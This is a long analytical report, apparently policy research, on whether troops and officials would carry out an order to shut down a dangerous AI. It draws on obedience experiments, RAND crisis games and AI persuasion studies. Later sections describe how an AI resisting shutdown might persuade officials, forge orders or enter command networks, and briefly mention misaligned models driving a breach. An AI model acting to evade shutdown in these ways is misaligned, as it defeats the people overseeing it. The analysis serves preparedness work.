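Almost all of this research used civilians, but Emilie Caspar, a neuroscientist at Ghent University, has run some of the few experiments with military participants. She also made the method less dependent on deception. *A novel experimental approach to study disobedience to authority* (Caspar, 2021) describes a version in which pairs of volunteers take turns giving each other real, mildly painful shocks.

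Caspar was also one of the researchers behind *Neuro-cognitive specificities in prosocial disobedience* (Tricoche, Rovai and colleagues, 2025), which compared 53 Belgian officer cadets with 56 civilians. Each participant lay in a brain scanner and watched live video of another person's hand. In each of two runs, the experimenter ordered a shock in 80 trials and no shock in 40. Every shock earned the participant five euro cents, which the cadets had to give away. Sixty-two percent of the cadets in one run and 66 percent in the other refused to give a shock in at least a tenth of the trials, compared with 75 and 71 percent of the civilians.

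The cadets were thus somewhat more obedient than the civilians, but all of them refused at least once, and six refused more than 90 percent of the orders to shock. Five civilians often gave shocks after the experimenter told them not to, which no cadet did.

These refusal rates depend heavily on participants having been told beforehand that they were not obliged to follow orders. The researchers told everyone this because nobody had disobeyed in pilot studies. Armies don't tell demolition teams the same thing. The experiment therefore shows how cadets differ from civilians when both have permission to refuse, but not how often either group would refuse without it.

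An earlier experiment, reported in *The effect of military training on the sense of agency* (Caspar, Lo Bue and colleagues, 2020), looked at whether soldiers feel responsible for what they do. Participants gave shocks either by choice or on command, and estimated the delay between their action and its result. People judge this delay as shorter when they act voluntarily, so psychologists use the estimates to measure the sense of agency, the feeling of having caused something. The researchers converted the estimates to a common scale on which lower numbers mean a stronger sense of agency.

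Orders weakened civilian students' sense of agency, with scores of −0.17 when they chose freely and 0.11 under orders. First-year cadets and privates showed no significant difference between the two conditions, apparently because their sense of agency was already weak when they chose for themselves. Senior cadets resembled the civilians, scoring −0.13 and 0.09. In the first of the two studies, whether a military officer or a civilian gave the orders made no difference.

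Each group had only about 30 to 40 people, and the researchers compared different people at different stages rather than following the same people over time. If the pattern is real, the private at the circuit breaker would feel less responsible for the result than the officer in charge. But Tricoche and colleagues point out that adults almost never disobeyed orders in experiments of this kind. It is therefore uncertain how much these feelings affect obedience.

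### Destroying objects

An experiment by Götz and colleagues is more directly relevant to property. They told 45 adults in Germany that the study was about what destruction feels like, then asked them to use a modified coffee grinder to destroy some coffee beans, then a handmade paper crane, and then seven live beetles, one after another, which a hidden compartment kept from harm.

When the experimenter told people to go ahead, 22 of 23 (96 percent) killed the beetles, compared with 7 of 22 (32 percent) when he reminded those who objected that the decision was theirs. Yet everyone ground the coffee beans in both conditions, and only one person spared the paper crane. People who killed the beetles reported more tension and less pleasure afterwards than they had after destroying the objects.

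The wording of the order hardly mattered when the target was an object, because almost nobody minded. This supports the optimists' expectation that soldiers would find it much easier to switch off machines than to shoot people. Milgram's results also support it, since obedience rose as the victim became harder to see and hear. So do the results of Tricoche and colleagues, whose cadets refused more often the sorrier they felt for the person in the video.

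But a data center, unlike coffee beans, has an owner, and a hospital may be using it. A soldier who cuts the power doesn't see the patients whose records vanish, so the experiments suggest that the soldier would probably obey, even if the shutdown killed more people than firing into a crowd would. In Afghanistan, the ministers who reversed the internet shutdown had seen some of the damage for themselves. Making a data center's users visible, for instance by putting a doctor at the gate, might make soldiers hesitate.

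### Why answers and actions differ

People often say they would refuse an order and then obey it. Milgram described his experiment to 110 people and asked when they would stop. All of them expected to stop before the end, at 450 volts, and a group of psychiatrists predicted that about one person in a thousand would get that far. In a column excerpted in UMass Amherst's *Carpenter Pens Column on Unlawful Orders*, Carpenter is cautious about the lab's own survey, calling it a "murkier question" whether troops would actually disobey.

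People answering a survey have no officer standing over them and face no penalty for the wrong answer. In September 2026, Campbell warned in *UN report says drug boat strikes are war crimes* (2026) that American troops who refused to attack suspected smugglers' boats could face serious consequences, although a United Nations expert thought the attacks might be war crimes. Milgram's participants also faced 30 small steps, each only slightly worse than the last, rather than one terrible order. An operation against a data center could proceed in steps too. Soldiers who had surrounded the building, escorted the staff out and cut the network cables might find it awkward to object when told to open the breakers.

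Surveys can also overstate obedience. "I would obey" is the professional answer, and a soldier may give it without picturing the order in detail. When the order comes, the soldier may know the people at the site, hear that other units are waiting or find that nobody can explain the purpose. Probably few of the South Korean officers who stalled in December 2024 would have told a pollster that November that they planned to disobey the president. Respondents who intend to obey also don't report that they might do so slowly.

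Surveys probably exaggerate open refusal, which is easy to claim but risky to carry out, and miss foot-dragging, which few people plan or admit to. For example, 20 percent of engineers might say in a survey that they would refuse to demolish a data center, but when the order came, almost none might refuse and a third of the units might arrive late.

### A survey experiment on data centers

Researchers could test the question directly with a survey experiment, in which each respondent reads one randomly chosen version of an imaginary order. Because chance decides who reads which version, differences in the answers show the effect of the wording. The order could vary in four ways:

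| Feature | Versions |
|---|---|
| Target | A data center that runs only the AI; one that also serves a hospital; one with staff still inside |
| Act | Cut the power; demolish the building |
| Source of the order | The president alone; the president with a judge's approval; a state governor |
| Experts | Nearly all think the AI is dangerous; about half do; few do |

This gives 3 × 2 × 3 × 3 = 54 versions. The researchers would not need a large group for each one, because they could compare everyone who read about cutting the power with everyone who read about demolition, whatever the other features were. The number of people needed for each side of a comparison is about

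n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × p(1 − p) / d²

where p is the share who would comply and d is the smallest difference worth detecting. The other numbers give the usual 5 percent risk of a false alarm and an 80 percent chance of finding a real effect. If p is 0.5 and d is 0.08, the size of the effect of the lab's legal reminder, n is about 613. Comparing two acts would then take about 1,230 people, and comparing any two of three levels of expert agreement would take about 1,840. With 818 people, as in the lab's survey, researchers could reliably detect a difference between the two acts only if it was about 10 points or more.

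Testing whether expert disagreement discourages demolition more than it discourages cutting the power is harder. Detecting an 8-point difference between those two effects would require about 4,900 people, roughly four times as many as the simplest comparison, even with only two levels of agreement. But this may be the most useful result, because a government could learn from it whether choosing a reversible act would offset the effect of expert disagreement.

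The survey should offer answers besides obeying and refusing, such as asking for written confirmation, consulting a lawyer or waiting to see what other units do. To estimate how many would quietly delay without making anyone admit it, researchers could use a list experiment. Half the respondents get four statements about how they might react and say only how many are true of them. The other half get the same four plus "I would find a reason to delay". If the averages are 1.9 and 2.2, about 30 percent would delay. Such estimates are imprecise, so they would need a larger sample.

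Researchers should survey the people who would do the work, such as army engineers, police officers and technicians at power companies. Respondents should read the hypothetical order before any questions about law or morality, because the sequence of questions greatly affected the lab's results. Researchers should also ask what respondents expect their colleagues to do. If most engineers would comply but thought most of their colleagues would not, the government's main problem would be coordination.

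American troops would not find the subject far-fetched, since the United States and Iran threatened each other's civilian infrastructure in July 2026, according to Human Rights Watch's *US, Iran Threaten Attacks on Civilian Infrastructure* (2026). Adding a version of the scenario about a foreign data center would show how much of any reluctance comes from the target being in the soldiers' own country.

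Researchers could then compare the survey answers with behavior in a drill. A unit that had taken the survey might get an unexpected order to cut the power at a disused building, and a message from a second officer questioning whether the order was valid. The time it took someone to open the breaker would measure foot-dragging better than the unit's survey answers.

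## Officials and the public when the threat is disputed

Soldiers sent to shut down an AI would want to know whether their own leaders agreed that it was dangerous. Exercises at RAND show how senior officials might argue about this in a crisis, and AI executives and politicians were already arguing about it in 2026.

### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercises

Smith and colleagues ran the same scenario four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025, with different players each time. Each run took two hours. The players acted as members of the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the cabinet-level officials who advise the president in a crisis. A facilitator played the national security adviser and asked them to agree on a recommendation.

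Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and other research organizations. The mix varied a lot from run to run. Nine of the 12 players in the third run were junior analysts, while the fourth had 11 officials and no analysts.

In the first turn, a cyberattack has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the United States. The attacker has targeted self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the systems that control water and power. Other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents are responsible. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and begun to take over factories. They do not communicate, and their motives are unknown.

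### Three suspects and three responses

In the first turn, the players' advice depended on whom they blamed.

| Suspected attacker | Response players favored | Role for China |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move first in places such as the Taiwan Strait | Enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Useful partner |
| A rogue AI | Lock down networks quickly to stop it from spreading | Necessary partner |

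The players thought the United States would have to choose between mobilizing against China and asking for its help. Two officials who wanted the same thing for the country could therefore give the president opposite advice because only one of them thought China was the likelier culprit. The players were also uncomfortable waiting for better evidence. They said that if they were unsure whether more attacks were coming, they would lean toward more aggressive action, even if it was disruptive.

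### Isolating data centers whoever is to blame

Players in the exercises also looked for what they called "no-regret" responses, steps that would make sense whoever the attacker was. They wanted to strengthen the defenses of critical infrastructure and military communications, prepare to neutralize dangerous robots and vehicles, and isolate data centers that might be compromised.

The case for isolating a data center depends on whether an attacker is using it, and hardly at all on who the attacker is. Let p be the chance that the site is compromised, H the harm that isolating it would prevent if it is, and C the cost of cutting off its customers. Isolating it is worthwhile when

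p × H > C

If H were $10 billion and C $500 million, the government should act once p was above 5 percent. Sending ships toward Taiwan, by contrast, helps only if China is guilty, so the argument for it could change with new intelligence.

"No-regret" is a little too strong, since a government that isolated a healthy data center would regret harming a hospital that relied on it. H also depends somewhat on the attacker, since cutting the cables would shut out a human hacker but not stop an AI running inside the data center.

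Even so, the idea could help a government persuade reluctant troops. An officer who thinks rogue AI is science fiction can still believe that somebody is attacking the power grid through a particular building. The government would need to convince the officer that the AI threat is real only if it wanted to go further, for instance by demolishing the site.

### Why players doubted a wide shutdown

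In every run, players questioned whether the United States could carry out a wide shutdown of cyber-physical systems, which are computers that control machinery such as cars or water pumps. They did not know which of these systems were in use or which were most vulnerable. They wanted a list of infrastructure to unplug but had none, so they started from the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors.

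Private companies make and run most of these systems, and many of the robots may come from abroad, so the government would need help from foreign firms too. Some players thought the off switches would have to be physical, in case the software was already compromised. In one run, players pointed out that the AI would probably have compromised the telephone and data networks, which would make it hard even to ask the companies for help.

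There are far fewer AI data centers than cars and pumps, so shutting them down should be easier. But the government may not have a full list of the data centers either. The Future Society, an AI policy nonprofit, writes that no US agency can verify where the most powerful AI chips are or what is running on them.

By the second turn, all four groups wanted to attack the AI but were unsure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating one infected data center to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, whose limits Vermeer has described.

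### A game that ended before anyone could refuse

The RAND exercises ended when the players recommended a course of action to an imaginary president, so there were no orders for anyone to refuse. The report by Smith and colleagues does not discuss troops disobeying or companies declining to cooperate. The players did want rules of engagement for an AI opponent and a way to coordinate with companies, but the obstacles they raised were mostly gaps in knowledge, equipment and planning.

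The players also didn't have to decide whether AI agents were responsible, which was the main point in dispute. A briefing at the start of the second turn confirmed it, and they had no reason to doubt the briefing. In a real crisis, the confirmation would come from an intelligence agency or an AI company, and some officials would distrust either source.

RAND uses games like this to find out which questions matter when nobody yet understands how the parts of a problem relate, and they work well for that. All four groups ended up arguing about attribution, so real officials probably would too. But the games can't show how often any outcome would occur, because RAND chose many of the players for their work on AI and changed the scenario slightly between runs. The players also had nothing at stake, whereas a real treasury secretary would be under pressure from banks.

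A third turn of the game could introduce refusal. The facilitator might announce that the president has accepted the group's advice, that a governor has told the state's National Guard not to take part, that the company has asked a judge to block the shutdown, and that army engineers are waiting at the gate for someone to confirm their orders. The players would then have to decide what to tell the engineers. This would show how leaders handle resistance but not how likely resistance is. To learn that, RAND would need to have some captains and power company technicians play themselves.

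### Who would declare the emergency

Governments have not settled when an AI incident becomes an emergency. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, another RAND report (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, July 2025), found no clear thresholds for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. There is also no consensus on which AI capabilities could lead to a loss of control or what the best warning signs are. The report recommends that governments and developers agree on a definition and detection criteria, and that developers set and rehearse rules for raising the alarm. Its main recommendations divide these tasks among developers, government departments and AI safety institutes, but do not make any one official responsible for declaring an emergency.

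Under American law, the president can declare a national emergency and a governor can declare one in a state. If Congress passed Ted Lieu's bill, the secretary of homeland security could order a shutdown. These officials could easily disagree, especially if they came from different parties.

Before the US government acted against an AI model in June 2026, Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, took its concerns about the company's new models to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (Axios, 2026) reports that Bessent was already involved because big banks planned to use one of the models, and it describes such decisions as running through improvised channels. The Trump administration later adopted a framework for AI models, but in October *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) pointed out that the administration had not published it and that outsiders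 could not tell which models it covered. While the framework remains unpublished, officers cannot check an order against it.

China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). The listing would make an order against an AI less surprising, but it doesn't settle whom a Chinese colonel should obey if two ministries disagree.

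Officials who agreed that an AI was to blame could still disagree about what to do. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) separates incidents in which regaining control would be extremely costly from those in which it would be impossible. Gruetzemacher argues that the priority in the second kind is resilience, meaning investment that leaves an AI less to attack. One minister might therefore want to destroy a data center at great cost, while another might think it was too late to regain control and want the money and soldiers used to protect the water supply.

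### The dispute among AI and political leaders

On November 30, 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed that Congress give the government power to block the training or release of dangerous AI models. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) lists his other proposals, which include mandatory risk assessments, independent audits, evaluators working inside the labs, and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a new model to develop the next one. The same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI called for shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the British prime minister's call for a global pact to keep humans in control.

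David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. He argued that big labs can afford the fixed costs of such rules but the many businesses that make small custom models cannot. Fortune (2026) reports that he had made the same accusation in August. Safety advocates reply that small models can be dangerous too, especially if anyone can download them and remove their safeguards.

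Sacks's point about costs is a fair objection to the proposal, whatever the danger. But his accusation also concerns motives, and some people on the left share his suspicion. Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, suggest that the real reason for a slowdown could be how fast Anthropic and OpenAI are spending money. This matters for a shutdown because the developer would often be the first to know that its model was dangerous. If a chief executive raised the alarm, many people would first ask what the company stood to gain.

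The split only partly follows party lines. Mills (2026), in *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter*, reports that leading Democrats demanded restrictions in November after reports of safety alarms inside the labs. Trump's own allies in the technology industry had been arguing since at least June over whether security concerns outweighed the need to stay ahead of China, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). Curi (2026), in *Washington's message to AI execs*, found that officials in October were losing patience with AI leaders, whom they saw as a political liability. By December, eleven weeks after Amodei's first appeal, Congress had passed no new law.

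In June, Anthropic complied with disputed export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5. According to the technology blog Techdirt, the controls were prompted by a jailbreak, a way of tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards. More than 30 people from industry and universities then signed a letter asking the government to free the company's model, partly because defenders needed it to fix weaknesses in their networks (Kelley (2026), in *Industry and academia call on administration to free Anthropic’s AI model*).

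The same company, Anthropic, had also refused the Defense Department's demands about what its AI should be able to do. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a risk to national security, and Anthropic sued. In August a federal court in California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic, Techdirt reports. But the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled against the company, which in October was asking that court to rehear the case (Frazier 2026, *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*). RAND's game did not include this kind of refusal by a company.

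### What the public thinks

The American public is more worried about AI than AI experts are. In 2024 surveys, the Pew Research Center found that 51 percent of adults were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 15 percent of AI experts. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, found that 64 percent of adults thought superhuman AI should never be developed, or not until it is proven safe. Support for oversight is also bipartisan. In one 2026 poll, 79 percent of Republicans wanted the government to test AI models before release.

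These figures suggest that a president who shut down an AI would begin with some public sympathy. But none of the questions was about soldiers, or about losing a service that people already use. People give up nothing by telling a pollster that AI needs more testing, whereas a shutdown might close their bank. Many people would also judge the order by the president who gave it. A Democrat who had feared AI for years might still suspect a Republican president of punishing a company he disliked, and a Republican with the same fears might suspect a Democratic president of the same thing.

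People's views of data centers don't reliably show what they think of AI. In a 2025 poll by the energy news site Heatmap, 44 percent of Americans said they would welcome a data center near their home and 42 percent said they would oppose one. Much of the opposition to data centers concerns electricity bills, water and noise. People who had fought a data center for those reasons might cheer when soldiers arrived to close it, and the soldiers might reasonably take the cheering as a sign that the operation was political.

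### How a split among leaders reaches a unit

Disagreement among leaders would probably affect a captain at a data center in one of three ways, even though the captain would not attend the meetings where they disagreed.

Disagreement among officials is plainest when they give conflicting orders. Suppose a governor has sent National Guard engineers to guard a data center, and the president wants its power cut. Something similar happened in Little Rock, Arkansas, in 1957, when the governor defied a federal court by using the state's National Guard to keep nine Black students out of a high school. President Eisenhower took command of the Guard and sent in about a thousand army paratroopers. By the end of November, the Guard had taken over protecting the students.

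The Arkansas National Guard obeyed when its orders were reversed, because everyone knew that the president could take command of it and had done so. Milgram's participants had no such rule for deciding whom to obey, and nearly all of them stopped when two experimenters disagreed. But the students reported more harassment after the paratroopers left, which suggests that some guardsmen put little effort into complying. Eisenhower also had weeks to resolve the dispute.

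Or the captain might receive a single clear order, but the reason for it is disputed. The government announces that an AI in the building is attacking hospitals. The company's chief executive publicly blames criminals using a stolen copy, a rival's chief executive says the government is right, and a senator says both companies want a subsidy. The soldiers read all of this on their phones before they arrive. They can't judge the technical evidence, so they have to decide whom to believe, and they can find someone credible to support whatever they already wanted to do. South Koreans were similarly split over whether there had been election fraud when troops went to the election commission.

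The third possibility is that the order changes. Officials in the position of RAND's players might decide on Monday that China was responsible and put the army on alert for war, then learn a week later that an AI was. They would be right to change their minds, but the captain would have heard two confident explanations in eight days and might wait to see whether the explanation changed again. A government could limit the damage by admitting its uncertainty from the beginning and giving orders that did not depend on who was responsible, such as isolating the building.

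Each of these makes delay easier to excuse, because an officer who waits for clarification when the leaders are visibly at odds looks prudent.

### Whether a deadly attack would end the dispute

One objection is that people argue like this only while the danger is hypothetical, and that politicians would stop accusing each other of regulatory capture if an AI killed thousands of people.

American history gives this some support. Three days after the attacks of September 11, 2001, the Senate authorized military force by 98 to 0 and the House of Representatives by 420 to 1. President Bush's approval rating in Gallup's polls rose from 51 to 90 percent within weeks. RAND's players also agreed more once they knew an AI was responsible. In the second turn, all four groups wanted to attack it and to work with China.

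People disagreed about what the Hugging Face breach showed about open-source AI. Perrigo (2026), in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*, reports that OpenAI's staff did not notice the breach for several days. Safety advocates saw it as the kind of warning they had long expected. Within a week, dozens of companies had formed an alliance to promote open-source AI tools for cyberdefense, arguing that defenders needed models they could inspect and run themselves. Hugging Face said it had detected the intrusion only with the help of a Chinese open model, after a closed one refused to help. Others came to fear open models more, because nobody can recall every copy of a dangerous one.

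People disagreed about what the breach meant, though nobody disputed which company's models were involved. OpenAI writes in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first saw the breach mainly as a security problem and later concluded that misaligned behavior had driven it. Because the breach killed no one, it is a weak test of the objection.

The anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people, are a closer parallel than the hijackings because the attacker was hidden. Some officials and commentators suspected Iraq or al-Qaeda, and the FBI spent years investigating the wrong American scientist. In 2008 it named another, who had killed himself before prosecutors could charge him. Some experts still doubt that he did it. Nobody in Washington denied that the letters were an emergency, but investigators still struggled to identify who had sent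 them.

In the first turn of RAND's game, too, 26 deaths made the players want to act but didn't give them a common target. A deadly attack would therefore probably end the split quickly if the AI's role was clear to everyone, for example because the developer confirmed it and the attack ended when the developer's machines stopped. If the cause stayed hidden, the pressure to act would grow faster than the evidence of who or what was responsible.

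Soldiers would probably be more obedient in that mood, even if the government had identified the wrong building. In August 2003, after American troops had obeyed the order to invade Iraq, a Washington Post poll found that 69 percent of Americans thought it at least somewhat likely that Saddam Hussein had been personally involved in the September 11 attacks, though he had not been.

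## Whether an AI could influence or replace the people who carry out the order

An AI trying to avoid a shutdown could talk to people in the chain of command, or send them forged orders and false reports. It might also be safer from a shutdown without doing anything, if the armed forces had come to depend on it or had given soldiers' work to machines.

### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in almost 19,000 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three of its four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then chatted by text, typically for 14 minutes, with an AI or a person who argued for the proposal, and rated their agreement again. Nobody told them whether they were talking to an AI or a person.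 A comparison group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

Talking to a persuasive AI raised agreement by about 13 points more than the unrelated chat did. No group of human persuaders matched that.

| Human persuaders | Points gained | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
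| 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters had chosen the topics themselves and spent about eight paid hours preparing. Many later spent another eight hours practicing against the AI and studying what it would have said in their place, but this did not significantly improve their results.

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can say. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. Conversations with more factual claims tended to be more persuasive, whether or not the claims were true, and participants were poor at noticing false ones. An AI arguing for its own survival could therefore be persuasive even if its claims were false.

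In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, while professional canvassers raised it by 7 pence. The AI's advantage therefore extends at least to small actions.

When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed the participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect the effect of the human persuaders. This fading would limit a campaign to win over an army years in advance, but it would make little difference if an officer talked to the AI an hour before giving an order.

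### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

People in these experiments had agreed to discuss a political topic. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when a chatbot argues covertly during ordinary use. They built an assistant much like ChatGPT and recruited 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. After four weeks, some participants received a version with secret instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. The others kept the normal assistant, and at the end some of them had one conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to change their minds.

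Eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation shifted it by 0.36. Support for a payment of $1,500 a month shifted by 1 percentage point after the covert persuasion and by 21 points after the open conversation. The 1-point shift was not statistically significant, although the shift of 0.034 standard deviations on the full opinion scale narrowly was.

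The covert version rarely had a chance to work. It mentioned basic income in only about 3.4 percent of conversations, and 40 percent of its users never saw a mention, even after the researchers added news stories and suggested topics to create more openings. The mentions were also short, with a median of 54 words per conversation compared with 212 in the open version. Velez and colleagues estimate that even among people who encountered the argument, the effect was only about a fifth as large as in the open version.

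Users also rated the covert version as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it. A company or an AI that pushed harder would probably have more influence but would also be easier to catch, for example by auditors who regularly asked the chatbot the same questions. But the researchers changed only the assistant's instructions, and a developer that trained a model to persuade might do better.

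### Why soldiers might respond differently

None of the participants in either study was under orders, had a sergeant beside them, or faced a court-martial. They lost nothing by changing their minds except, in the charity experiment, part of a pound. In Milgram's experiments, people obeyed an authority even when they plainly wanted to stop, so a soldier half convinced by an AI might still open the breaker. Soldiers also have people in their platoon whom they know and trust, and Hackenburg and colleagues note that AI may have less of an advantage over such people than over the strangers who acted as persuaders in their study.

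Soldiers at the gate of a data center are unlikely to have a 14-minute conversation with the AI inside, and their commander could collect their phones. People who work at desks are more exposed to an AI's influence. A military lawyer might ask a chatbot whether the demolition order was legal, and a minister's aide might ask one to summarize the evidence. The assistant in the covert experiment had to wait for a suitable topic to come up, but in a crisis about an AI, many officials might raise the topic themselves.

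Soldiers and police might dismiss arguments from the system they had been ordered to shut down, but only if they knew the source, and a chatbot from another company could be running a copy of the same model. An AI could also work through human allies of the kind Karnofsky describes. If it persuaded one respected retired general, the troops would hear its case from someone they trusted, and doubt about the order could spread across the force.

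So a government has more reason to worry about an AI persuading a few well-placed people shortly before a decision than about it winning over an army. The experiments make that kind of targeted persuasion seem possible, but nobody has tested it on officials making a decision with serious consequences.

### How much armed forces use AI

In December 2025 the US Defense Department opened GenAI.mil, a secure website that gives its staff access to commercial AI models. By September 2026, according to a senior official, 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used it, and about half a million were using it almost every day (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*). Only about 80,000 had been using this kind of AI at the start of 2025. That same week in September, another official said the site had had more than two million users in a single week (Graham,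 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). The two figures conflict, but both mean that most of the department has tried it.

Much of the military's use of AI is office work. Pentagon staff have used it to write reports to Congress (Hale, 2026, *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*), and a Pentagon task force has used it to streamline the work of units such as the 82nd Airborne Division (Collins, 2026, *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon’s AI Transformation*). The Maven Smart System, a platform for analyzing intelligence, is closer to the fighting and has over 100,000 users, according to Harper. Researchers quoted in Defense One (2026) write that the United States, China and Russia are all experimenting with AI that helps commanders make decisions.

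For now, this reliance may be widespread but fairly shallow. One official told Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, that staff could not submit work without running it through AI at least once. Another said that 20 minutes with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, on a home computer achieved as much as four hours on government systems. If GenAI.mil shut down tomorrow, many reports would be late, but most brigades could probably still move and fight.

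### What officers say about trusting it

Officers use AI more than they trust it. In October 2023 Paul Lushenko, of the US Army War College, surveyed officers at that college and its naval equivalent, which train many future generals and admirals. Each officer read nine descriptions of an imaginary AI system used in a large war (Lushenko 2026, *AI, trust, and the war room*). The descriptions varied at random in features such as the system's purpose, its precision and how much control humans kept. The officers then rated their trust in the system, and Lushenko converted their ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

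| Feature of the AI | Average trust |
|---|---|
| Maximum precision | 0.70 |
| Moderate precision | 0.59 |
| Humans and AI share control | 0.68 |
| Fully autonomous | 0.59 |
| Causes the most civilian deaths | 0.47 |

One officer wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is." But none of these averages is very low, and even full autonomy reduced trust by only about a tenth of the scale.

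The survey is small and getting old. *Trust but verify*, Lushenko's Modern War Institute article on what appears to be the same survey, reports nearly 100 good responses and warns that they do not represent the American military. Lushenko collected them two years before GenAI.mil opened. *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* (Lushenko, 2023) points out that officers may approve systems they don't trust. Skepticism therefore doesn't prevent dependence. An officer may doubt every answer from a supply-planning system and still have no other way to locate fuel.

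Officers who are wary of AI would probably find it easier to believe that an AI had become dangerous. But they may be less wary of the systems they use most, which gather intelligence, because they trusted AI more for that than for carrying out strikes.

### The order to give up Claude

The nearest thing to a real test of this question came in 2026, when the Defense Department had to give up an AI that its staff relied on. That AI, Claude, was the first model of its kind on the department's classified networks. The department and Anthropic disagreed over contract terms that would bar Claude's use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous lethal weapons. Vincent reports that the department insisted on being free to use it for "all lawful purposes".

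Officials expected cutting ties with Anthropic to be disruptive. One conceded that Claude would be hard to replace quickly because other companies' models were behind in specialized government work (Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026)). On March 3, Hegseth gave the department and its contractors six months to stop using Anthropic's tools.

Some users stalled on replacing Claude, and others prepared to return to it because they expected the two sides to settle, according to Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026). Feaver's model predicts this when people think punishment is unlikely or the order will not last. Users estimated that replacing Claude could take up to 18 months because many other tools depended on it (Capacity's *Replacing Claude could take 18 months*).

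The Pentagon took about seven months to stop using Anthropic's tools, missing the deadline by about a month. Under Secretary Emil Michael told reporters that by September 10, staff had moved roughly 90 percent of the classified work to other models. In early October the BBC reported that the department had stopped using the tools, according to Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026). Qué!'s *El Pentágono deja de usar Claude de Anthropic* (2026) complained that nobody had explained the delay, but a Korean account of the BBC's story, 정 (2026), *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, attributes it to the number of systems that contained Claude.

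The staff obeyed, late and with some grumbling, even though the order came from a contract dispute and few of them probably thought Claude was a threat. They might have moved much faster if they had believed Claude was attacking the country.

They also had months to find a substitute, and several companies were eager to provide one. In an emergency, a general might have to agree within an hour to give up a system that has no replacement yet.

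An army with several AI suppliers could more easily shut down a dangerous model because it could switch to another developer's. Michael called it a mistake for the Pentagon to have relied on only one model, and GenAI.mil now offers Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok. Switching would not help if the government distrusted all the models or if they ran in the same data center. Graham reports that the Pentagon's top AI officer has dismissed calls to slow AI development as "unilateral disarmament". Officers who agreed would probably resist an order to switch off every model at once. An army that regularly practiced working without AI would have less to fear from such an order.

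### Forged orders

If an AI could give the orders itself, it would not have to persuade anybody. In 1906 a shoemaker named Wilhelm Voigt put on a second-hand captain's uniform, stopped some soldiers in a Berlin street and led them to occupy the town hall in nearby Köpenick. They arrested the mayor, and Voigt left with the town's cash. He also had the post office block calls to Berlin for an hour so that nobody could check his story.

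Recognizing a voice used to offer some protection against false orders. During the July 1944 plot against Hitler, Major Otto Ernst Remer's battalion was sealing off government buildings in Berlin on the plotters' orders. Joseph Goebbels put Remer on the telephone to Hitler, whom the plotters had declared dead. Remer knew the voice and turned his troops against the plot. Today software can copy a voice from a short recording. In March 2022, hackers put a fake video on a Ukrainian news site in which President Volodymyr Zelensky told his soldiers to lay down their arms. The video was clumsy and Zelensky quickly denied it, but such fakes are much better now.

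A forger also has to get the message into a channel that soldiers trust. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network unaided. The network had no active defenders, and armies guard their command systems more closely than most companies guard their networks. Even so, governments should probably assume that a capable AI could get into some of the networks that carry their orders.

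### How soldiers can check an order

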